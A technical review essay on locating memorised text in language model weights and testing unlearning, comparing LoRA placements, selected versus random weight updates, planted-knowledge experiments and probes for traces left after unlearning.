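Rank can have a large effect on memorisation. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model memorised almost none of a set of duplicated medical records at rank 4, but nearly half of them at rank 1,024. In *where to insert lora adapters*, Raschka recommends reporting both rank and the number of trainable parameters. Comparing placements at equal rank shows what the extra capacity adds in practice, while comparing them at equal parameter count comes closer to isolating the effect of placement.

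Researchers can match rank, parameter count and update length at once by training only 1,024 of the 14,336 neurons in a gate or up matrix, because that block has the same shape as W_V. The result could depend on which neurons they pick, so they would need to repeat the test with several random selections.

MLPs did better than attention in two comparisons at roughly equal parameter counts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random token sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorisation. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per trainable parameter and attention adapters stored 2.03. The attention adapters had a rank of 8 and the MLP adapters a rank of 5. The higher rank should have helped attention, because storage per trainable parameter rose with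 rank in other runs.

The second comparison, in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, used Llama 3.1 8B. Attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each configuration but measured how well the model learned to follow instructions, not how much it memorised. Neither study tested W_V separately from the other attention matrices.

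### How a 74% advantage disappeared

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of denominator can matter. Their method adds facts to a model whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. It trains small adjustments that stay within each weight's rounding interval, so rounding the weights again reproduces the original file. To find the best place for new facts, they trained rank-64 adjustments on invented facts in one part of a 28-layer model at a time.

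| Measure | Attention | MLPs | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 25.3% | 43.7% | MLPs |
| Bits learned per million weights in the part | About 8.5 | About 4.9 | Attention, by 74% |
| Bits learned per million trainable numbers | 117 | 118 | Almost equal |
| Bits learned per point of perplexity lost on other text | 705 | 594 | Attention |

Attention's 74% advantage comes from the rank. The attention matrices have about 352 million weights and got 25.7 million trainable numbers, or 7.3% as many. The MLP matrices have about 1,057 million weights and got 44 million, or 4.2% as many. Attention therefore had about 1.75 times as many trainable numbers per weight, which accounts for the whole lead. Liu and colleagues point this out themselves and warn that using the wrong denominator leads to a confident but false headline claim.

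They also corrected an error in the baseline. Each run rounded only the matrices it was going to train, so the runs started from slightly different models. An earlier version of the analysis had compared them all with a fully rounded model, which had a perplexity of 28.67. Training MLP layers 0–8 gave a perplexity of 27.98, so it seemed to do no damage. But that run had started at 26.45, so training had raised perplexity by about 1.5.

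Training the MLPs in layers 19–27 gave 13.5% recall, while training those in layers 0–8 and 9–18 gave 5.8% and 6.0%, below the 6.5% expected from guessing. This is evidence against shallow MLPs as a place to add new facts under this method. It doesn't test shallow value matrices, because the researchers did not divide attention by depth or train W_V alone.

### Blocks that are sensitive to any text

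Some blocks have large gradients whatever text the model is given. Most recent language models use Pre-LN, a design that normalises the input to each attention and MLP part. *NormFormer* (2021) reports that this design tends to make gradients larger in earlier layers than in later ones. The analysis in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) predicts this even for an untrained model. As the gradient travels back towards the input, each layer adds a term to it. Before training, these terms are roughly independent, so the variance of the gradient can only grow.

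Training can change this pattern. In GPT-Neo 125M, gradients on non-memorised text were largest in the middle layers. Architecture alone does not determine a model's general sensitivity, so that sensitivity has to be measured.

W_V can also have large gradients for a reason unrelated to memory. Many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, a pattern called an attention sink. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients add up at its value vector. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured gradients at the input to attention in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. In a model they trained themselves, the excess came mostly through the values and partly through the keys, while the queries showed no such peak.

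The first token could therefore dominate the gradient of W_V on any text. Computing the score with and without that token would show how much it contributes to the score.

Similar token vectors can also make W_V look more important than W_Q. If all the vectors a head attends to were identical, moving attention between them would not change the head's output, so the gradient of W_Q would be zero. In the experiments in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), query gradients shrink relative to value gradients as the vectors become more correlated.

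Adapter experiments have the same problem. Tan and colleagues repeated their comparison on a frozen network with random weights, adding one trainable number to scale its output. MLP adapters still stored about 3 bits per trainable number, and attention adapters stored 2.3. A random network has no memories, so this gap must come from the architecture and the training procedure. A large update isn't a sign of memory either. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, training pushed the weights in the middle MLP layers closest to their limits, yet recall there was no better than guessing.

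The remedy is to repeat each measurement on text the model has not memorised. That control text should match the memorised passages in two respects:

- **Loss.** The gradient at the score of the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99 it is 0.01, and at p = 0.3 it is 0.7, so a poorly predicted control text will have much larger gradients for reasons unrelated to memorisation.
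- **Repetition.** Text that a model predicts confidently without having memorised it is often repetitive. If only the control text repeats itself, the comparison may find the weights that copy phrases from the prefix.

Non-repetitive text that a model predicts almost perfectly without having memorised it may be hard to find. It is also useful to fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of passages. Each passage is then memorised in one copy and new to the other, so the comparison uses identical wording, although the loss still differs between the copies.

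Ablations need the same control. Without it, the general damage from zeroing Pythia's input embeddings would have looked like a loss of memory.

### Combining scores from several layers

Researchers also use gradients to estimate how a training example affected a model's predictions. A simple method, TracIn, takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and a test example's gradient. A positive result suggests that training on the first example also helps with the second. Because whole-model gradients are so large, many studies use only some of the layers. Influential work from 2022 recommended using the word embeddings at the start of the model, arguing that gradients from different examples cancel out less there.

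Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this advice on four models. They added wrong labels to the training data for eight language tasks, estimated each example's influence from one group of layers at a time, and removed the 30% with the lowest scores. They then retrained the model. Its accuracy had little or no correlation with the amount of cancellation in the group of layers used.

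The best layers varied by model. In the 32-layer Mistral 7B, layers 8–15 did best, closely followed by layers 0–7. In the 24-layer RoBERTa-Large, layers 18–23 did best. For Llama 3.2 1B, no group of layers did better than removing examples at random, so a ranking of its layers would mean little.

The usual way to combine layers is to average their scores, but positive and negative scores can cancel out, and one layer with large scores can outweigh the rest. Vitel and Chhabra instead let each layer vote for the examples it scored lowest. In Mistral 7B, this moved TracIn on the final classification layer from 12th place to first, without any change to the model or its gradients.

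Averaging block scores over passages carries the same risk. Suppose block X scores 90 on one passage and 1 on nine others, while block Y scores 5 on all ten. X has the higher average, 9.9 to 5, but Y scores higher on nine passages. Reporting each block's median rank alongside its average would show this.

The study also favours value matrices in one result, since the adapters on W_V identified the largest share of mislabelled examples among the attention adapters. But they worked best in the middle layers of larger models and the later layers of smaller ones, which does not support a focus on shallow layers. Finding mislabelled examples is also a different task from finding where a model stores a passage.

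### Would the same block win again?

A ranking from one set of passages may not hold for another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this problem for circuits by resampling the data 100 times and comparing the resulting circuits. They used the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

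Changes in method had a larger effect. In one case, the researchers took the median of the scores instead of the sum and replaced activations in a different way. The circuits from the two methods had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. Some of the variation was real, because a connection's effect differed between inputs even when the researchers computed it exactly. Gradient approximations added more variation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

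A better estimator can help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a method that was at least as stable as a standard one. But different prompt templates also activated different circuits, so a ranking averaged over mixed passages might not describe any of them well. Both studies used short grammatical and numerical tasks, and rankings for memorised passages may be more or less stable. Researchers could test this by resampling the forget set and reporting how often each block ranks first.

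Training adds further noise. Liu and colleagues ran the same configuration twice with the same random seed, and recall was 41.3% in one run and 34.9% in the other. A 5-point gap between two blocks, with one run each, would therefore be very weak evidence that one matters more.

The learning rate can matter even more. In the same study, a model with 4 billion parameters trained with ordinary LoRA recalled 97.6% of a set of real facts at a learning rate of 0.0001 and none at 0.0002, although the higher rate had worked well on a smaller model. Tan and colleagues found that a learning rate can also suit one type of matrix and not another. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, MLP adapters stored about 2.3 bits per trainable number at both 0.001 and 0.003. Attention adapters stored 0.53 bits at the lower rate and none at the higher one, so a test at 0.003 alone would have suggested that attention can't memorise.

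Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found the same problem in comparisons between versions of LoRA. Of the 64 studies they reviewed, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for ten methods, the best results were within 1–2% of each other, although the best rates differed by as much as a factor of ten. In theory, the best rate is lower where the loss curves more sharply. Weight blocks probably differ in curvature too, so using one rate for all of them would favour some over others.

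### A test that would isolate shallow value matrices

A fair test would cross depth with matrix type. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven attention and MLP matrices each, so dividing the layers into four groups of eight gives 28 combinations, or cells. All layers have matrices of the same shapes, which means that size can't affect comparisons between depths for one type of matrix. For comparisons between types, these ranks give every adapter exactly 368,640 trainable numbers:

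| Matrices | Trainable numbers at rank 1 | Rank for an equal budget |
|---|---|---|
| W_V and W_K | 5,120 | 72 |
| W_Q and W_O | 8,192 | 45 |
| Gate, up and down | 18,432 | 20 |

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Choose memorised passages and matched control text, and set some of both aside for the final test.
2. For each cell, train adapters to forget the passages at several learning rates, and choose the best rate for that cell.
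3. Using the chosen rates, train each cell again with several seeds and forget sets.
4. Compare how many of the reserved passages the model stops reciting once the loss on the control text has risen by a fixed amount.
5. Repeat the comparison with equal rank and with equal update length.

If the aim is to remove particular passages, the final test should instead train on the reserved passages, using the learning rates chosen earlier, because making a model forget some passages may not make it forget others.

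The claim about shallow value matrices could mean that this cell does best, or that depth and matrix type have a special effect in combination. To test for a special effect, let F be the share of passages forgotten and compare W_V with another matrix type M:

I = (F_V,shallow − F_V,deep) − (F_M,shallow − F_M,deep)

Suppose that W_V removes 70% of the passages in shallow layers and 50% in deep ones, while the up matrix removes 60% and 40%. Shallow W_V removes the most, but I is zero because both matrices remove 20 points more in shallow layers than in deep ones. If the up matrix removed 40% at both depths, I would be 20 points, and the advantage of shallow layers would be specific to W_V.

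A cell can also come first by luck. If all 28 were equally good and their measured scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would typically appear about 6 points above average. The researchers would therefore need to retest the leading cells with new passages and seeds.

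## Do the selected blocks beat randomly chosen ones?

Selected blocks usually beat random ones when researchers delete a small number of neurons, but often don't when they retrain a larger share of the weights. In one experiment, retraining a random tenth of a model's MLP vectors removed planted knowledge as effectively as retraining the vectors that held it. A model's forgetting is therefore weak evidence that a method chose the right weights.

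### Many updates suppress the same output

Changing one token is enough to stop a model from reciting a 50-token passage exactly, and many different updates can change a token. A block with a small gradient can have the same effect as one with a large gradient if its weights change more. Protecting the retain set rules out some updates, but a block with millions of weights usually leaves many others.

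A matched random control shows how much the selection itself contributes. The experimenter repeats the update with randomly chosen weights of the same number and type, trained with the same effort. How much a selection can gain over this control depends on its size. If g is the gradient of the whole model and the selection contains a share s of the weights, a random selection has on average

‖g_random‖² = s‖g‖²

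No selection can have a gradient longer than ‖g‖, so for an update of fixed length, the best selection's initial advantage over a random one is at most a factor of about 1/√s. If every selected weight moves by the same amount instead, as in Adam's first step, the limit is about 1/s.

| Share of weights updated | Largest advantage, fixed update length | Largest advantage, equal step per weight |
|---|---|---|
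| 80% | 1.1 times | 1.25 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 32 times | 1,000 times |

These limits apply to how fast the model forgets at the start, and a random selection may catch up with longer training or larger steps. In the GPT-Neo study, the random 0.1% of weights had only ten steps to catch up. When 80% of the weights are selected, a good selection can hardly make the model forget faster than a random one, so any advantage must come from doing less damage.

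### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Doubts about treating successful edits as evidence of location first arose in research on facts rather than passages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could recall. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test, on the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the last MLP matrix in one layer, to make the model give a false answer.

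Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits generally worked no better at layers with a large tracing effect for the fact in question. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

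ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closest to unlearning. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

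They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates in other layers. If so, tracing may correctly show which activations carry a fact and still be a poor guide to which weights to change. Similarly, in the KUDA experiments, the layers with the largest tracing effects were among the worst to update. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where the model stored the fact.

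### Three selection methods against random vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, extended the same doubt to unlearning. They worked with MLP "value vectors", the columns of the last matrix in each layer's MLP, not with the attention value matrix W_V. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget 10% of the questions and answers in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

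They compared random selection with three ways of ranking the vectors. The Activations method picks vectors that contribute strongly to the MLP output on the forget set. MemFlex picks those with a large forget gradient that points in a different direction from the retain gradient. The third method averages WAGLE's score over each vector. In every case, they trained 10% of the vectors with NPO.

The researchers blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 proportions to trace the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, because a single result can favour a method that forgets a lot or one that preserves a lot. They measured memory by extraction strength, which is high if the model needs only a short opening to complete an answer. The "area" in the table summarises the trade-off curve, and higher is better. "Forget quality" compares the model with one that never saw the forget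 set, at the point where general utility has fallen by 5%. It is negative here, and values closer to zero are better.

| Selection | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

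Random selection came first in every column. Its lead over WAGLE in area is clear on OLMo but negligible on Llama, where the random runs had a standard deviation of 0.005.

WAGLE and MemFlex were not designed to rank whole vectors, so this test may have put them at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran WAGLE in its original form on Llama, selecting 80% of individual weights. WAGLE's selection had an area of 0.532 and a forget quality of −13.54, compared with 0.536 and −11.40 for a random 80%. Any two selections of that size share at least three quarters of their weights, so a large gain was unlikely. Still, the result does not support the idea that WAGLE's improvement over training all the weights came from choosing the right ones.

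### Planting the knowledge in a known place

Perhaps the three methods just looked in the wrong places. To test this, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the location of the target knowledge:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained model on the retain set. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning, because it has never seen the forget set.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
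3. They chose another 10% at random from the remaining vectors.
4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same model, once by updating only the planted region and once by updating only the other region.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning objectives (NPO, WGA, DPO and RMU). WGA raises the loss on the forget set, giving more weight to tokens the model predicts with high probability. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer, and RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set in a random direction. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve.

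| Objective | Llama: planted region | Llama: other region | OLMo: planted region | OLMo: other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The largest gap between regions was 0.007, smaller than the standard deviation across seeds for a single setting, which ranged from 0.011 to 0.030. Counting forget quality as well, the planted region did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. None of the differences was statistically significant. With only five seeds, a small advantage is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

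This is surprising because the model differs from the ideal one only in the planted region's vectors, so restoring their earlier values would remove the knowledge exactly. No change to the other region can do that. But the unlearning objectives don't use the earlier values. They reward any update that changes the outputs or representations in the required way, and many updates to the other region do. In Llama, 10% of the vectors contain about 188 million weights, while TOFU has only 4,000 questions and answers.

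To give the training a more specific target, the researchers also trained each region in Llama to reproduce the ideal model's MLP outputs in every layer. The other region again got about as close as the planted one.

The planted region also had no special advantage in protecting the retain set. Step 1 trained all the weights on that set, so the planted vectors also contributed to answers the model was supposed to keep.

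The result is good evidence that, for these objectives, effective unlearning doesn't depend on updating the particular vectors that learned the material. But both regions consisted of the same kind of vector, scattered at random through the whole model, so the experiment could not show whether updating shallow layers works better than updating deep ones, or whether updating W_V works better than updating an MLP matrix.

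### Random masks in an image classifier

Lee and colleagues used a statistical test that looks for differences, and failing to find a difference does not show that two methods are equivalent. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested for equivalence directly, counting two selections as equivalent only if the data showed that the difference between them was within 5 percentage points.

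Their experiments concern image classes, not text. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then made it forget one class at a time, such as cats. The method they examined, SalUn, selects the weights with the largest forget gradients and trains them so that the model gives the forgotten images random wrong labels. The comparison runs trained a random half of the weights, all the weights, or the half with the highest Fisher scores, which are based on squared gradients. All runs used the same objective, learning rate and amount of training.

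All the runs reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. The researchers then looked for traces of it in the network's internal features. They averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and checked how often other images of that class were closer to this average than to the average of any other class. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Forgotten images recovered |
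|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% |
| SalUn's selection | 93.2% |
| Random half | 93.9% |
| Fisher selection | 93.4% |
| All weights | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |

The selections passed the equivalence test because all of them failed, leaving the features almost as revealing as before unlearning. The experiment therefore can't show whether selection would matter with an objective that worked. On CIFAR-100, this measure was too noisy to compare SalUn with the random half, but the selections were equivalent on both datasets when measured with a simple classifier trained on the features.

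Habbati and colleagues also examined which weights SalUn selects. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared forget gradient was in the later layers, but so was about 95% of the retain gradient. The weights selected for two different classes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.397, and those selected for a class and for the retained images had an overlap of 0.395. Two random halves of the weights would overlap by 0.333. The weights with large gradients were therefore ones that mattered for images in general, much as some blocks in a language model have large gradients on any text.

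In another test, the researchers froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the first 24.8% of the weights, where the gradients were small. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy on the other classes was as high as in a retrained network, so forgetting did not require large gradients.

Location did affect the features, however. On CIFAR-100, the early update left 59.0% of forgotten images recoverable, compared with 25.5% for both SalUn and the retrained network. Two updates that look the same from a model's answers can therefore leave different amounts of recoverable information in its features.

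### When selected neurons clearly win

Deleting neurons gives a very different result. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), all five methods of finding the neurons behind memorised text beat random selection by a wide margin. The study used two tests.

The first, INJ, has a known answer. The researchers took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model until it had memorised the sentence, changing only a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP value vectors. Each vector belongs to one neuron, so they could check how many of the right neurons a method found. In Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% of the vectors changed and the same number of neurons picked, a method called Hard Concrete found 46.4% of the right neurons, compared with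 0.1% for random guessing.

Hard Concrete gives every neuron an adjustable switch. It trains the switches to keep the loss on one sequence low while leaving as few neurons on as possible, then selects the neurons that stay on. Because it trains all the switches together, it can find groups of neurons that matter jointly. Methods that score neurons one at a time did worse.

In the second test, DEL, nobody knows in advance which neurons are the right ones to select. The researchers collected sequences that the models had memorised in pretraining, removed the neurons selected for one sequence, and measured what the model forgot. The table shows how removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons in every layer except the first affects Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy is the share of the last 48 tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text.

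| Neurons removed | Accuracy on the target sequence | Accuracy on other memorised sequences | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | 0.37 |
| Most active | −26.8 points | −8.1 points | 0.45 |
| Random | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | 0.02 |

Random neurons are a weak control because many of them probably contribute little to the sequence. The most active neurons are a stronger control, and Hard Concrete still removed about twice as much of the target as removing those neurons did. The other memorised sequences are also a useful control, because they show whether removing neurons selected for one text affects recall of another. They lost much less than the target, but the loss was far from zero, so the selection was only partly specific to its target. In GPT-2 XL, removing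 the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the recall of others.

Chang and colleagues argue that deletion is a better test of where memorised text is stored than retraining. Deleting a neuron only removes its contribution, whereas gradient updates can train the remaining weights to suppress an output.

They also used deletion to look for a single storage layer in GPT-2 XL. Removing a fixed number of neurons disrupted the target sequence more when they were spread across 47 layers than when they all came from one. The only exception was the layer nearest the input, but removing neurons there also severely damaged the other memorised sequences. This is evidence against a selective store in the first MLP, though the study did not test attention.

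### Training memorisation into chosen neurons

Tests with planted text may make memorised text look easier to locate than it is in ordinary models. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Removing the neurons identified by integrated gradients was highly effective against the random strings but much less so against the natural stories. Pruning, the other method they tried, did more general damage to the model when it removed the stories.

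Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, where the model memorises natural text partly with features it also uses for language in general. They prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent favours this solution over one that keeps the memory separate. A random string has less in common with other text, so it may be easier to remove.

The researchers tried to force the separation during training by letting repeated stories update one group of MLP neurons and all other text update the rest. The model learned general language less well, and its performance came to depend on the memorisation neurons, so removing them did further damage. The stories therefore couldn't be removed cleanly, even though the researchers knew which neurons had learned them.

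Their own method, MemSinks, trains a shared set of neurons on every sequence. It also assigns each sequence a fixed subset of a second set of neurons, the sinks, and activates that subset whenever the sequence appears. Other sequences overwrite a sink less often than a shared neuron, so memorised details can build up in the sinks while the shared neurons learn what many texts have in common. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

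In the small model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. General performance was similar to that of a normally trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, MemSinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories.

The results support choosing a location before training, but they don't show how to find one afterwards. If Ghosal and colleagues are right about entanglement, an ordinary model may have no set of weights that holds a natural passage and little else.

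### A reply in favour of precise updates

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that it is useful to know where a model stores information. They planted the personal details of invented people in versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings and the last two layers. Ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups then formed the forget set, and the other three formed the retain set.

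The researchers checked whether three existing methods had mainly changed the weights that held the forget set. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. Yet it made the model forget the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, which applies simple gradient difference to the correct weights only. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can stop giving an answer without a change to the weights where the answer was learned.

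OracleGrad did less damage to general ability than SimNPO. It also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses when the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then prompted them repeatedly. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, SimNPO was as resistant to recovery as OracleGrad.

This comparison doesn't isolate location, because OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their objectives as well as in the weights they update. A matched control would apply gradient difference to as many randomly chosen weights as OracleGrad updates. Unlike the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the design also favours OracleGrad, because Boglioni and colleagues planted the retain set in separate weights. OracleGrad could not overwrite those weights, while a random selection would include some of them. A precise update may therefore help most when the material to remove and the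 material to keep are in different weights, which entanglement would prevent.

### What separates the wins from the ties

The next table orders the experiments with random controls by the share of weights or neurons changed.

| Experiment | Share changed | Type of change | Selected compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, image generator | A few neurons | Switched off | Much better |
| Stoehr and colleagues, GPT-Neo | 0.1% of weights | Trained for ten steps | Much better |
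| Chang and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | 0.5% of MLP neurons in most layers | Deleted | Much better |
| Lee and colleagues, planted knowledge | 10% of MLP vectors | Trained | No clear difference |
| Habbati and colleagues, image classifier | 50% of weights | Trained | Equivalent on the more stable measures |
| Lee and colleagues, original WAGLE | 80% of weights | Trained | No better |

The selections that beat random ones are small, and most of them involve deletion. A few random neurons are unlikely to include the ones that matter, and deleting them doesn't let the model learn a substitute. A large random selection offers many ways to produce the same output, and training can find one. The table can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of the type of change, because only the GPT-Neo study trained a very small selection, and its ten training steps gave the random weights little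 chance to match the selected ones.

None of the planted-knowledge experiments treated W_V separately, so they don't test the claim about shallow value matrices. Researchers could test it by planting some passages in shallow value matrices and others in deep MLP matrices, then trying to remove each set by editing each location in turn. The edited blocks would need to be the same size, and the edits would need to do equal damage to other text.

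Suppose that updating the shallow value matrices removed 70% of the passages and updating the deep MLP matrices removed 40%, regardless of where the researchers had planted them. Shallow W_V would then be the better place to intervene, but removing a passage by updating it would not be evidence that the passage was stored there. If updating each set of matrices instead removed 70% of the passages planted in that set and 40% of those planted in the other, successful forgetting would be some evidence of where the model had stored the text.

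## Is the memorised text removed or only hidden?

Unlearning usually hides at least part of what it is meant to remove. Models often produce it again after brief retraining or when prompted differently. Most of this evidence concerns facts, and few studies have run the same checks on memorised passages.

Recovery also tests localisation. If a block held a passage and an update erased it from that block, the model should be no closer to reciting the passage than a model that never saw it. If the passage returns quickly, useful information survived somewhere in the model. The developer may have chosen the wrong block, or an update to the right block may have suppressed the passage without erasing it.

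### What each check can prove

Consider again the invented model in which four blocks, each a single number, determine one word of a passage. The model recites the word when the margin m is above zero:

m = n(w + 8g) + s − 1

Training on the passage raised w from 0 to 3 and g from 0 to 0.25. Suppose one developer suppresses the word by lowering s to −5, and another by setting n to 0. The last column shows how much m rises if retraining increases all four numbers by the same small amount δ.

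| Model | n | w | g | s | m | Rise in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the passage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 10δ |
| s lowered to −5 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | −5 | −1 | 15δ |
| n set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 6δ |

All three models have the same margin, so an extraction test can't distinguish them. Retraining exposes the first developer's edit, because the model relearns the word faster than the untrained model learns it. The second developer's model relearns more slowly than the untrained one, even though w and g still have their trained values. Setting n to 0 stopped them from affecting the output, and restoring n to 1 would immediately return the margin to 4. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, although fast relearning is evidence that it survived.

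Researchers use three main checks.

| Check | Procedure | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to recognise memorised text from the model's activations | The activations still differ between memorised and other text | The information may be in a form the classifier can't read |
| Relearning | Retrain briefly and compare with a model that never saw the text | Something survived that speeds up learning | The update may have blocked access to the text |
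| Recovery without retraining | Round the weights or change the prompt | The model can still produce the text, unless the prompt supplied it | Another prompt or format may still work |

### A probe tested on sequences it has not seen

A probe trained on one memorised text and one control text succeeds easily, because it can just recognise the words. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, therefore test their probe on texts that it did not see in training. Their memorised texts are mainly software licences, code and web boilerplate. Each has a paraphrase in a similar style that the model has not memorised. For example, the opening of the MIT licence, "Permission is hereby granted", becomes "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". The procedure has four steps:

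1. Put 24 neutral openings in front of every text, and record the residual stream at the last token at each depth.
2. Set aside one memorised text and its paraphrase, and train a linear classifier on the other pairs.
3. Test the classifier on all 24 versions of the two texts set aside.
4. Repeat for every pair and average the accuracy.

With shuffled training labels, the probe's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second control, the probe had to distinguish two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. Its accuracy still reached about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral 7B, so a high score does not necessarily reflect memorisation. Rupa and Andy therefore subtract the accuracy on this control from the accuracy on the original task. The remaining gap, averaged over the layers, was 0.347 for Pythia-70M, 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 for Mistral 7B.

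A Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, also had an average gap of 0.188. The trained model's gap on the same texts was 0.323, so more than half of it could come from the architecture and the choice of texts. The two models differ more clearly when compared layer by layer. In the random model, the gap was largest in the first layer, at 0.327, and disappeared by the sixth and last. In the trained model, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the last. A positive gap in the shallow layers is therefore very weak evidence that they hold memorised text.

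The probe may also respond to how predictable a text is. In a larger test with 30 memorised texts from the Pile, the gap peaked at 0.413, but the model predicted 98% of the tokens in those texts and only 35% in the controls. When the researchers gave memorised and control continuations the same prefix and similar words, accuracy in the trained layers fell to between 59% and 73%.

### What the probe found after unlearning

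The researchers trained a four-layer model with about 810,000 parameters to recall one secret sentence, then applied five published unlearning methods. Four of them (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and training the model to say "I don't know") reduced the secret's probability from 1 to about 0.0001 or less. The fifth, gradient ascent, did not reduce it. The probe's accuracy was 1.000 after all five.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model had memorised only one secret, so the probe could not be tested on other memorised text. Rupa and Andy acknowledge this problem for a similar set of one-secret models, where they call the probe saturated by construction. They also compared the secret sentence, which ends in a number, with the same sentence ending in a different number. The probe still scored 1.000, and they conclude that it was not reading the number. But the number is the only difference between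 the two inputs, so nothing else could distinguish them. A model that had never seen the secret might give the same score.

A second small model, trained on nine secrets, allowed a proper test on unseen sequences. The researchers used distillation, training this model to imitate another that had never memorised the secrets. Recall fell to almost zero, with hardly any loss of general performance. The probe's best accuracy was still 0.922, compared with 0.661 for the model being imitated. This comparison is much better evidence that a trace survived, because it includes a model that never memorised the secrets.

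On Pythia-70M, accuracy at the deepest layer was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 after four of the methods. But with only seven memorised texts, these scores are hard to distinguish from chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best layer each time, the top 5% of scores began at 0.929.

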